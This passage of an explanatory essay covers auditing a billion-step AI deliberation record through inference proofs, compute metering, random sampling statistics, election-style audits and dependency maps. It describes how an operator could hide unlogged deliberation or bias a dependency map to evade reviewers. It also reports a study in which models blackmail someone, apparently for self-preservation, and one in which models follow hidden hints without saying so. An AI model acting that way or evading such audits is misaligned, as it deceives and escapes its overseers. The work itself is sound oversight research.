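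Reviewers still have to trust the programs. Anthropic's team checked its protocol with formal proof software but does not promise that the paper, the protocol and the running code agree, as Help Net Security notes. Two other proposals aim for less computation or fewer restrictions. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the server commit to all its intermediate values and reveal a small part of them. This takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof. Song (2026), an independent researcher, claims in *FlashProve-Next* to prove replies from ordinary serving software with random sampling, though his complete proof for a model of only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

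Until such systems handle the largest models, an operator could use hardware to attest every step and let reviewers recompute a sample. A forger would then have to defeat both checks. Reviewers cannot use any of these methods to determine whether the written reasoning reflects what drove the model's answer.

### Comparing declared text with metered computing

All three methods start from text in the record. Comparing the amount of declared text with the computing provider's bill or with meter readings could still reveal deliberation that the operator never logged. Arms-control researchers call this compute accounting, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how outside sensors might supply the measurements.

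Suppose the meters show 111,000 GPU-hours. If each GPU writes 1,000 tokens a second, that is just enough to produce the 400 billion tokens in the record. But the speed depends on the length of the prompts, the number of requests processed together and the quality of the software. If it could be between 800 and 1,200 tokens a second, the same GPU-hours could have produced between 320 and 480 billion tokens. At the upper end, 80 billion tokens, or 200 million steps, would be missing from the record. Training runs have a similar problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which chips perform 50 per cent more operations than the operator declares, because they repeat some calculations to save memory.

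Reviewers can narrow the range by rerunning a few hours of the declared work on the same machines and measuring its speed. They could also assume that the operator worked as efficiently as possible, and ask it to account for all the remaining time. But this comparison can expose only large-scale hidden work, such as a second complete deliberation. It would miss a secret debate of 1,000 steps, which would be a millionth of the total.

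Electrical measurements can show what kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current a GPU drew and trained a detector on permitted work only. The detector caught all 188 episodes of forbidden training hidden among ordinary replies, typically within three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours. A detector like this might reveal the operator secretly retraining a model halfway through the debate. Unlogged deliberation would be much harder to detect, because it is the same kind of work as declared deliberation. Reviewers also can't meter chips they don't know about, so an operator could still rehearse the debate in another building.

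## Reading a random sample and stating what it shows

Commitments and authenticity checks can give reviewers good reason to think they have the text that the named models wrote. But someone has to read that text to find out whether the reasoning is sound and the debate fair, and the hundred reviewers in the running example have time to read only 72,000 of the billion steps. If they draw those steps at random and find no flaws, they can put an upper limit on the number of flawed steps in the whole record. The limit is low enough to rule out widespread bad reasoning, but far too high to rule out a few flaws in the steps that decide the conclusion.

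### What to settle before the draw

The operator should divide the record into numbered steps before publishing the final root, so that nobody can later dispute which passage is step 618,204,331. Each step should also cite whatever it relies on. Many flaws are visible only when two passages are compared, as when the threshold changed its meaning in the earlier example. A random sample has about one chance in 190 million of containing both the definition and the step that misuses it. If the later step cites the definition, a reviewer only has to draw the later step, which has about one chance in 14,000 of being in the sample.

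Reviewers also need a shared rule for what counts as a flaw. A totalist might mark as unsupported every step that mentions a threshold. Reviewers can agree to judge only whether the cited grounds support the step, not whether they accept those grounds. They must also decide whether a step that reasons correctly from a mistaken one is itself flawed. Counting such steps as flawed makes an early mistake easier to find, because thousands of later steps may depend on it. But a reviewer with nine minutes can't follow a long chain of citations back to its source, so the figures below count a mistake only at the step where it first appears.

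### Drawing the steps with dice

An operator who knew which steps the reviewers would read could keep flaws out of those steps. To prevent this, reviewers can choose the steps using public randomness, meaning random numbers generated in the open after the operator has committed to the record.

Colorado uses a publicly generated random seed to choose which ballots to check in its election audits. In 2025, county clerks counted ballots until 14 November, and on 17 November the state held a public meeting to roll 20 ten-sided dice, one for each digit of the seed (Colorado Secretary of State, *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election*, 2025). A program then turned the seed into a list of ballots to check. The Secretary of State also publishes a video of the meeting and hashes of the counties' files. In Georgia, 20 participants rolled one die each, so no single person produced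 the number (Homan, *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election*, 2026).

Reviewers could hash the seed together with the number 1, convert the result to a number between 1 and 1 billion, and read the step of the deliberation with that number. They would then do the same with 2, 3 and so on, skipping any repeats, of which they should expect two or three. Anyone with the seed could reproduce the list of steps.

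The sample has to be drawn only once. Even if a record had so many flaws that only 5 per cent of seeds would miss them all, an operator who could try 59 seeds in private would have a 95 per cent chance of finding one of those seeds. Colorado's election audit rules give officials little opportunity to do this. According to Verified Voting, a US organisation that tracks election procedures, the rules set the draw for the thirteenth day after the election and require officials to choose the contests to be audited before then.

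### Judging each step twice

For each step on the list, a coordinator checks the inclusion proof and sends the text and the passages it cites to two reviewers. Neither reviewer sees the other's verdict or knows which model wrote the step. Ideally they wouldn't know the record's conclusion either, though that would be hard to hide if the deliberation is famous. If either reviewer reports a flaw, a third examines it, and the group publishes the step with the reviewers' reasons.

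Judging every step twice requires either another hundred people or halving the sample to 36,000 steps. The calculations that follow assume the extra hundred people. Halving the sample would double all the upper limits.

### The chance of missing every flaw

Let N be the number of steps in the record, f the number of flawed ones and n the number in the sample. The first draw misses every flaw with probability (N − f)/N, the second with probability (N − f − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. When the sample is a small part of the record, these factors are almost equal, so:

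```
chance of missing every flaw ≈ (1 − f/N)^n ≈ e^(−nf/N)
```

This holds even if all the flaws are in one debate, as long as reviewers draw each step separately from the whole record.

The 95 per cent limit is the number of flaws, f, at which a sample would have only a 5 per cent chance of being clean. Setting e^(−nf/N) to 0.05 gives nf/N = 2.996, or roughly 3, so f/N is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without the complication can conclude only that its risk is probably below 3 per cent.

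If a sample of 72,000 steps contains no flawed ones, the upper limit on the flaw rate is 3/72,000, or one step in 24,000. In a record of 1 billion steps, that limit allows about 41,700 flawed ones. A higher confidence level raises the limit, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that works for any level. At 99 per cent, 4.6 replaces 3, and the limit allows about 64,000 flawed steps.

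The 95 per cent describes the sampling method. If more than 41,700 steps were flawed, fewer than 5 per cent of samples would be clean. It is not the probability that this record has fewer flaws, which would also depend on what the reviewers believed beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against using the upper limit as a cautious estimate in later decisions, and recommends stating prior beliefs openly. Supposedly neutral priors can give different estimates. If reviewers start by treating every flaw rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, a clean sample gives an expected 13,900 flawed steps. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives about half that.

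A sample of moral philosophy with no flaws would be surprising. If the reviewers confirm one flaw, the upper limit rises to about 65,900 flawed steps, and if they confirm ten, to about 236,000. If they find 720, they can estimate that 1 per cent of the record is flawed, give or take 0.07 percentage points. Random sampling is best suited to estimates like this. The reviewers could also study the 720 examples, and might learn that most of the flaws came from one model or misrepresented one side.

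### The predictive value of a pass

If the record has only ten flaws, all in steps that decide the conclusion, the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 10 × 72,000 / 1 billion, or 0.072 per cent. So the sample will almost certainly be clean whether or not those ten steps are flawed.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how much confidence a clean sample should give. Their measure, the predictive value of a pass, is the probability that a record is sound given that a partial check found no flaw. Let p be the probability that the record was sound before anyone checked, and q the chance that a flawed record passes. If a sound record always passes, Bayes' rule gives:

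```
predictive value of a pass = p / (p + (1 − p) × q)
```

Imagine 200,000 records, half of them sound and half with ten flaws. All 100,000 sound records pass, and so do 99,928 of the flawed ones. Someone who gave the record a 50 per cent chance of being sound should therefore raise that to 50.02 per cent after a clean sample. The result is very different if the alternative is a record with many flaws:

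| Flaws in an unsound record | Chance that 72,000 steps include one | Predictive value of a pass, from a prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.072% | 50.02% |
| 1,000 | 6.9% | 51.8% |
| 10,000 | 51.3% | 67.3% |
| 41,700 | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Bańka and Chudziak tested the formula on sets of 10 to 80 claims from FEVEROUS and FEVER, two datasets that label each claim by whether the evidence supports it. The reliable sets contained only supported claims, and the others included one, two or five that were false or unsupported. For each combination of settings, they made 1,000 sets of each kind and ran 20 simulated checks on each set, using the labels as the verdicts of error-free reviewers.

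When five claims were checked, unreliable sets with two bad claims passed 22 per cent of the time if they contained 10 claims and 88 per cent of the time if they contained 80. The predictive value of a pass fell from 82 to 53 per cent as the sets grew. The figures for FEVER were nearly the same. When the number of bad claims grew with the set, staying at 20 per cent of it, the predictive value fell only from 82 to 76 per cent.

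These simulations could hardly have contradicted the formula, since the draws were random and the reviewers made no mistakes. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that they did not test human checkers or AI-written text, and that real errors may differ in importance. Their results are most useful as a warning about the record's length, because an operator could add a billion harmless steps and halve the chance that a sample of 72,000 would include any of the ten flaws.

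They also calculate how many checks a given level of confidence requires. With two bad claims and a prior of 50 per cent, reaching 80 per cent confidence takes 5 checks in a set of 10 claims and 40 in a set of 80. How much confidence people need depends on the stakes. If accepting a sound record does V units of good and accepting an unsound one does L units of harm, they should accept only when the predictive value is at least L/(V + L). If a mistaken policy for settling other star systems would do 99 times as much harm as a correct one would do good, people would need 99 per cent confidence. With a prior of 50 per cent and ten possible flaws, reviewers would have to check about 370 million steps to reach that level.

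In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026), an independent researcher, finds a similar barrier to measuring the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. The gap becomes undetectable when the sample size multiplied by the error rate falls below about 1. For ten flaws in the running example, that product is 0.00072. Wang concludes that better models are harder to audit. Better deliberations also seem harder to audit, because a random sample is least informative about a record in which nearly every step is sound.

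### Flaws that reviewers miss

All these figures assume that reviewers recognise every flaw they read. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises anyone reading a report of zero harmful events to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked. If a pair of reviewers catches only 60 per cent of the flaws it reads, the sample is only as informative as 43,200 steps read by perfect reviewers, and the limit rises from 41,700 to about 69,400.

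If two reviewers each caught 60 per cent of flaws independently, together they would catch 84 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, because a subtle equivocation that fools one philosopher will often fool another.

The coordinator can measure the catch rate by planting steps with known flaws among the real ones. If the pairs catch 120 out of 200, the estimate is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 53 to 67. A cautious coordinator would use the lower end, which puts the limit near 78,600. The reviewers must not handle the inclusion proofs, because planted steps would have none and the reviewers could recognise them. Planted flaws may also be easier to spot than the mistakes of a very capable model, and then even the cautious figure would be too favourable.

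Reviewers make the opposite mistake too. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give a correction for both kinds of error, which they apply to AI models that judge other models' answers. In terms of flaws, it is:

```
true flaw rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)
```

Suppose reviewers flag 1.1 per cent of steps, catch 60 per cent of flaws and wrongly flag 1 per cent of sound steps. The corrected flaw rate is about 0.17 per cent, or 1.7 million steps. If the false alarm rate is 1.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the corrected flaw rate is zero. When flaws are rare, nobody could know the false alarm rate precisely enough for the formula to help, so a third reviewer has to decide whether each flag is correct. Choi and colleagues also point out that a judge who accepts nearly everything can look accurate.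 In a record with 41,700 flawed steps, a reviewer who passed every step without reading it would be right 99.996 per cent of the time.

A report on the clean sample could read: "We checked 72,000 steps, chosen at random after the operator had committed to the record, and found no confirmed flaws. Assuming we catch 60 per cent of the flaws we read, we are 95 per cent confident that fewer than 69,400 of the billion steps are flawed. If only ten steps were flawed, we would almost certainly have missed them all."

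### Steps from the same thread

Steps in the same debate thread tend to share faults, because they often have the same authors and assumptions, so the twentieth step read from a thread adds less information than the first. Reviewers might still prefer to read 20 steps from each thread, since they would have to learn its background only once, but a sample of 72,000 steps would then come from only 3,600 threads.

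Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation. It is 0 when steps from one thread are no more alike than steps from different threads, and 1 when every thread is either flawed throughout or sound throughout, in which case reading 20 steps from a thread is no better than reading one. To correct for the similarity, reviewers divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of steps read per thread and ρ is the correlation. With 20 steps per thread and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 6.7, and the effective sample falls to about 10,700 steps. The limit rises to about 279,000 flawed steps, or 465,000 if reviewers also miss 40 per cent of the flaws they read.

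To make up for this, reviewers would have to work 6.7 times as fast, which means about 90 seconds a step, and reading alone takes 75 seconds. Taking five steps from each thread would be more reasonable, since the divisor would be 2.2 and reviewers would break even at about four and a half minutes a step. The correlation has to come from a pilot study or another record, because reviewers can't estimate how flaws cluster from a sample with no flaws.

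Dividing the record into groups and sampling from every group can make an estimate more precise. Choi and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 exam questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. The method works even if that confidence is inaccurate, because the checks within each group are random. With 200 checks divided equally among the groups, the typical error in estimating the model's accuracy was 4.56 percentage points. It fell to 2.46 points when larger groups received proportionally more checks. A plain random sample of 200 would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points, so grouping helped a little with proportional checks but made the estimate much less precise with equal ones. Reviewers could catch decisive flaws much better by choosing the steps most important to the conclusion, but they would need to know which steps those are.

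### Why election audits need so few ballots

Election officials often solve a similar problem with a small sample. In a risk-limiting audit, they compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the reported result until the evidence for that result is strong enough, counting every ballot if necessary. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong result. Colorado set it at 3 per cent in 2025.

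Suppose a million people vote and the reported winner leads by 510,000 to 490,000. One misread ballot can change the lead by at most two votes, which is why *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) works with discrepancies between −2 and 2. If the reported winner actually lost or tied, at least 10,000 ballots, or one in every hundred, must have been misread. A random sample of 300 would then have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. *Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (2016) describes a method with a 1 per cent risk limit whose initial sample is about 10 divided by the margin, expressed as a fraction of all ballots. For a 2 per cent lead, that is about 500 ballots, and the number hardly depends on the size of the electorate.

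Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues (2018), in *Bernoulli Ballot Polling*, studied a design that gives each ballot a 1 per cent chance of entering the sample. They calculated that, if the reported margins in the 2016 US presidential election were right, this design would have had at least a 99 per cent chance of confirming the result in 42 states at a 5 per cent risk limit. The remaining states were more likely to need extra ballots.

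An argument can have a far smaller margin than an election, because a single false premise may overturn its conclusion. In a record of a billion steps, that is a margin of about one in a billion, and reviewers would have to sample 950 million steps to have a 95 per cent chance of reading the false one.

Election officials can also fall back on a full count. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) calls an audit risk-limiting only if it guarantees a known minimum chance of a full hand count whenever the result is wrong. A sound rule for enlarging the sample also matters more than a large initial sample. Reviewers of a billion steps can enlarge their sample a few times at most, so they cannot guarantee a minimum chance of a full review.

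Some parts of a deliberation do resemble an election. The models might judge a million imagined populations one at a time and conclude in 62 per cent of cases that adding barely happy lives made things worse. The margin over the opposite verdict would be 24 per cent, and by the Australian formula an audit of that tally could start with about 42 randomly chosen judgements. But the models would still need an argument from the tally to a policy, and one bad step in that argument could ruin the conclusion.

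### Audits that choose where to look next

A reviewer who finds a bad argument will want to look for more like it. This is risky with ordinary statistics, because someone who keeps checking and stops at a convenient moment can make almost any result look significant. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) offer a method in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that lets auditors choose each case based on earlier results and stop whenever they like.

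The method works like a series of bets. Suppose an auditor is testing the claim that at least 95 per cent of the steps in every large group are sound. The auditor starts with £1 and bets that only 80 per cent of the steps in some group are sound. Each flawed step multiplies the stake by 0.20/0.05, or 4, and each sound step multiplies it by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. If the claim is true, the auditor can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 5 per cent. Three flaws in the first nine steps would bring the stake to about £22.80, so the auditor could stop and reject the claim. *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities* (2026) relies on the same guarantee to let election auditors stop early.

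In simulations with science questions, an auditor who already knew where the model was weak could reach a verdict after 15 to 25 observations. Zhou and colleagues also tested a model that extracted facts about patients' lives, such as their housing, from medical notes. It agreed with human readers 88 per cent of the time overall, but as little as 58 per cent in some of the 28 categories. An automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories.

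This could work well for checking fairness. If replies on behalf of totalism make up 6 per cent of the record and a third of them misrepresent it, an auditor who suspects this could show it after reading about ten replies. But the experiments tested only for groups that made up at least 5 per cent of cases, or 50 million steps in the running example, so they did not test whether the method can find ten isolated flaws.

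Passing this kind of audit is also weaker evidence than failing it. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid procedure can usefully declare a pass before the auditor has used up a budget of checks set in advance. Even then, a pass shows only that this auditor's strategy found no weak group. In their simulations, auditors who followed a fixed plan often passed models that had a serious weakness.

In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) aim for a different guarantee, a limit on the share of all errors that escape review. A model gives each decision a confidence score. Human experts check every decision that scores below a threshold and a random few of those above it. When a spot check finds an error, the threshold rises sharply, so the experts check more decisions. In a deliberation, an AI reader could score each step, and reviewers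 would spot-check the steps that scored above the threshold.

The guarantee assumes nothing about the quality of the scores, but it assumes that the experts are always right and it needs many errors. The share of errors that go unreviewed can differ from its target by up to (1/η + 1/γ) divided by the expected number of errors, where γ is the chance of a spot check and η controls how fast the threshold moves. If reviewers spot-check one step in 14,000, the record must contain at least 278,000 errors for them to be sure of coming within five percentage points of the target. In two of the tests, which involved unsafe replies from language models, 30 and 21 per cent of the cases were errors. For rarer errors, Gibbs and colleagues offer a guarantee on unreviewed errors as a share of all decisions. A record with ten corrupt steps in a billion would meet almost any target of that kind, even if nobody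 had reviewed any of the ten.

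## Tracing the conclusion back to the steps it rests on

A uniform sample would almost certainly miss a handful of decisive flaws, so reviewers need to find the steps the conclusion depends on. They can use a dependency map, which shows the earlier steps that support each claim.

### How to draw a dependency map

A drastically shortened version of the argument in the running example might have six claims:

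```
A  A life's welfare means its welfare over the whole lifetime.
B  Adding a life below a certain threshold of welfare
   makes a population worse.                               needs A
C  Under the policy, all the added lives would fall
   below the threshold.                                    needs A
D  The policy would make the population worse.             needs B and C
E  Settlers should not make the population worse.
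F  Settlers should reject the policy.                      needs D and E
```

A reviewer starts at the conclusion, F, and works backwards. F depends on D and E, D depends on B and C, and B and C both depend on A. The search stops at claims with no further support in the record, such as E, which is a basic moral premise. Any step in the full record that the search never reaches is idle, because the conclusion does not depend on it, even indirectly.

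The map also has to show whether a claim needs all its supports or only one of them. Suppose the models had a second argument for D that didn't mention a threshold. E would still be load-bearing, but B and C would not, since D would still have support if either failed.

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. The researchers asked language models to find the links between steps and their premises in solutions to maths problems. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, found 90 to 94 per cent of the links, depending on the set of problems, and 69 to 86 per cent of the links it proposed were correct. Models were also 6 to 16 percentage points more accurate at classifying errors when they checked each step against its premises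 alone. Current models would presumably find these links more accurately, but moral arguments leave more of their premises unstated than solutions to maths problems do.

A missing link does more harm than an unnecessary one, which only wastes some of the reviewer's time. If the map doesn't show that C needs A, a reviewer who receives C and its listed supports won't see the definition, so they can't notice that C measures welfare at a single moment.

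The best time to record the links is during the deliberation. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes models that write one thought at a time and mark where each ends. It argues that this works better than dividing up finished text, because sentence boundaries often don't match the steps of the reasoning. The models in a deliberation could add each step's citations as they write it. Drawing the map afterwards can take a lot of computation. One of the methods that Mukherjee and colleagues tried checks every pair of steps separately, which would take about 500 quadrillion queries for a billion steps. Whoever draws the map should give a reason for each link, as the prompt in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) requires, so that reviewers can reject bad links quickly.

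### Checking steps in proportion to their importance

Suppose the conclusion rests on 5,000 of the billion steps. The hundred reviewers have time for 72,000 ten-minute checks, so they could spend 144 minutes on each of those steps. Fourteen quick readings would probably be a poor use of that time, because reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. Two reviewers could instead spend 72 minutes each following the step's citations back and looking for counterexamples.

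Importance is usually a matter of degree. Reviewers could estimate how far their confidence in the conclusion would fall if a step turned out to be wrong, and use that as the step's weight. They would then draw steps at random with probabilities proportional to the weights. If step i has weight wᵢ, all the weights add up to W, and reviewers make n draws:

```
chance of never drawing step i ≈ e^(−n × wᵢ / W)
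```

If 5,000 steps share the weight equally, each has about a one in 1.8 million chance of going unread. A step with a hundredth of that weight would have an 87 per cent chance of going unread.

Financial auditors do something similar when they sample pounds instead of invoices, which makes a £10,000 invoice a hundred times as likely to come up as a £100 one. If reviewers found no flaws in 72,000 draws, the rule of three would let them say with 95 per cent confidence that flawed steps carry less than 1/24,000 of the total weight. But the weights are only estimates, and a step wrongly given zero weight will never come up, so reviewers should make some of their draws uniformly. If they split the checks equally between weighted and uniform draws, each load-bearing step still gets seven checks, and the 36,000 uniform checks can reveal widespread flaws elsewhere.

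### Testing the map

Whoever draws the map decides what reviewers check. An operator who knew that C was weak could link the conclusion to a better-argued step nearby, and few reviewers would read C. Honest map-makers can also get different maps from the same text by giving different instructions. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) prompts a model to list only direct dependencies and to omit any link it would give a confidence below 0.3. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) prompt the model to list dependencies comprehensively and ensure that a path leads to the final answer. A model that follows the second prompt may invent a link where the argument has a gap.

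One way to test the map is to delete a step it treats as unnecessary and check whether the conclusion still follows. If it doesn't, the map is wrong. But choosing steps at random is likely to miss rare errors. If the map has left out 50 steps that the conclusion depends on, 10,000 random deletions have about one chance in 2,000 of hitting any of them.

It is better to delete all the idle steps at once. That leaves the 5,000 steps the conclusion depends on, which contain 1.5 million words and would take one person about 104 hours to read. Where a claim has several lines of support, the reader also needs one of them. If a careful reader can't reach the conclusion from this material alone, the map is incomplete.

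Readers can fill gaps in an argument without noticing, and so can models. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true statement about a polynomial and asked it to write the same argument in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The model instead produced a correct proof with a different factorisation. A model testing a map might repair the argument in the same way, so the tester should have to name the step that supports each move.

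Another kind of deletion test removes a sentence and has the model write the rest of its reasoning again. Bogdan and colleagues did this for the sentences in 20 solutions to difficult maths problems, generating 100 continuations for each sentence. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until its thirteenth sentence, where it started converting the number to decimal. That sentence made the right answer, 19, much more likely. Across the solutions, sentences that planned or reconsidered an approach tended to affect the answer more than calculations did.

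A deleted idea often comes back a few sentences later, which can make an important step look unnecessary. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) kept regenerating the text until the idea stayed out. They studied a scenario in which models blackmail someone, apparently to preserve themselves. Removing every statement about self-preservation hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail, while removing their plans had a larger effect.

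These experiments measure what led a model to its answer, which may differ from what the written argument needs. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) therefore treats a map of a model's reasoning as one of the model's outputs and makes no claim about the hidden process behind it. For people deciding whether to act on an argument, the logical test of what the argument needs matters more. But if the argument needs a step and removing it never changes what the models conclude, they may have reached the conclusion for some other reason.

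Some influences can't be traced to a single step. Macar and colleagues told a model that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and examined cases where the model adopted that answer without mentioning the hint. The bias usually grew gradually during the reasoning. A slanted prompt could affect a deliberation in the same way, and reviewers might find each essential step acceptable by itself.

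Two parties, preferably a totalist and a defender of the critical-level view, can also draw maps separately. Suppose each party lists 5,000 steps that the conclusion rests on, and 4,000 are on both lists. If they missed steps independently, the total number of such steps is about 5,000 × 5,000 / 4,000, or 6,250. The two lists together contain 6,000 steps, so about 250 are on neither. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate an animal population from the number of animals they catch twice. The real number of missing steps is probably higher, since both parties are likely to overlook the same unstated assumptions. Reviewers should check every step on either list, and opponents in a debate can choose further branches to examine.

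Two maps may agree much less than this. Bogdan and colleagues compared two automatic measures of how strongly each sentence depends on earlier ones, and found an average correlation of only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The measures should differ somewhat because they capture partly different things, but it would be rash to rely on either one to choose what reviewers read.

### How errors accumulate

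Even with a perfect map, small risks add up along a chain of reasoning, as in the earlier example of 1,000 steps. If a chain has 200 necessary steps, each with an independent 99.9 per cent chance of being sound, the whole chain has a 0.999^200, or about 82 per cent, chance of being sound. At 99 per cent a step, the figure falls to about 13 per cent. If the conclusion needed all 5,000 load-bearing steps, each would need about a 99.999 per cent chance of being sound to give the whole chain a 95 per cent chance. These figures are somewhat pessimistic because they assume that flaws occur independently. If flaws cluster, the same number will spoil fewer chains.

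Checking the steps and finding no flaws can greatly increase confidence in the chain. Suppose each of the 200 steps has a 99 per cent chance of being sound, which gives the whole chain a 13 per cent chance. If reviewers who catch 90 per cent of flaws find none, the chain's chance of being sound rises to about 82 per cent. If the reviewers catch only 60 per cent of flaws, it rises to about 45 per cent.

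The same arithmetic applies to the links in the map. If a model has a 92 per cent chance of finding each link, roughly GPT-4o's rate on the maths problems, it has about a 1 in 17 million chance of tracing a chain of 200 links without missing one.

Mukherjee and colleagues use the term "accumulation error" for a step that is valid in itself but rests on a faulty premise. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts by an AI model a day after publishing them. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error invalidated a central argument and a construction that two other manuscripts relied on. Once reviewers have found a flaw, a program can follow the map forward and list every step affected by it.

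Separate lines of support can make a conclusion much safer, because it fails only if all of them do. Suppose there are three lines of 200 steps, and each step has a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct. The chance that at least one line is sound is then about 99.4 per cent. If each step has a 99 per cent chance instead, that falls to about 35 per cent, so a few extra lines don't make up for careless reasoning.

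The lines also have to be separate. If the three lines share 20 of their 200 steps, the 99.4 per cent falls to about 97.6 per cent, which makes failure four times as likely. Moral arguments that look different often share a definition or an intuition. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* similarly warns that a single wrong link where chains merge can corrupt the final answer.

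### Why a few random places can be enough in mathematics

Under certain conditions, a checker can detect a single error in an enormous proof by reading only a few symbols. This follows from the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem, which computer scientists proved in the early 1990s. Anyone with a formal proof can rewrite it so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen symbols, however long the proof is. The new version is longer, but its length grows only as a fixed power of the original length. A correct proof always passes. If the statement has no valid proof of the permitted length, any submitted text will fail at least half the time, and 20 separate checks reduce the chance of accepting it to about one in a million.

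The rewriting spreads each part of the proof over the whole text. Suppose a proof consists of 1,000 numbers. Its author finds the polynomial of degree at most 999 that takes those values at the points 1 to 1,000, then writes down its value at a million points. Working with remainders after division by a large prime keeps the numbers small. Two different polynomials of that degree can agree at no more than 999 points. Changing one of the original 1,000 numbers therefore changes at least 99.9 per cent of the million values, so comparing the two versions at one random point will almost certainly reveal the change. A full PCP construction also turns the rules of inference into equations between polynomials, so an invalid step makes the equations fail at a large share of points. Further random tests check that the text is close to a polynomial.

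Ordinary prose has no such redundancy. One wrong step in the record may leave the other 999,999,999 unchanged. Encoding the words as polynomials wouldn't help, because the theorem also requires rules that let a machine decide whether each step follows from earlier ones. No such rules can settle whether "welfare" has the same meaning in two passages, whether an analogy is fair, or how much weight an intuition about barely happy lives deserves. The models could write their argument in a formal language, with moral premises as axioms, and a computer could check the deductions. But people would still have to judge the axioms and decide whether the formal version matches the prose.

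### Long proofs that few people have read

Most mathematical proofs are also in prose, and mathematicians sometimes rely on ones that hardly anyone has read in full. The best-known example is the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its proof takes up more than 10,000 pages in several hundred articles by about a hundred authors. Daniel Gorenstein, who led the effort, announced its completion in 1983, but one part depended on an unfinished manuscript about a class known as quasithin groups. Mathematicians used the theorem for two decades before Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled this essential gap in 2004 with about 1,200 pages of new argument. The theorem held, and the proof could be repaired without redoing the rest because specialists knew which results depended on the missing part.

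AI systems now produce long proofs much faster than specialists can read them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, after giving a model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many are over 100 pages long. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 of them and thought seven were relevant, Infobae reports. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a colleague of its writer could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. OpenAI has also announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, a foundation of particle physics, but a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it.

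Lean can check such proofs without anyone reading them. Authors can mark an unproved step with the word "sorry", so a finished proof should contain none. Quartz (2026) reported that ten earlier OpenAI results met this standard. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported that only 127 of the 372 problems that OpenAI said its model had solved in October came with machine-checkable code. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs. The blogger thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs. Lean should catch a sign error, but three cases are too few to show how much difference it makes.

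A Lean proof verifies only what is in the code, which may differ from the paper's text. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two for OpenAI's solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. At one point, the paper states a bound that requires four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean result requires five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution. But anyone relying on an intermediate result in the paper would have to check it separately.

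Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than deciding whether any given program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no computer can do. This result is about translating all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out a careful translation of a particular one. Moral prose would be harder to translate than mathematics, since philosophers often disagree about what their central terms mean.

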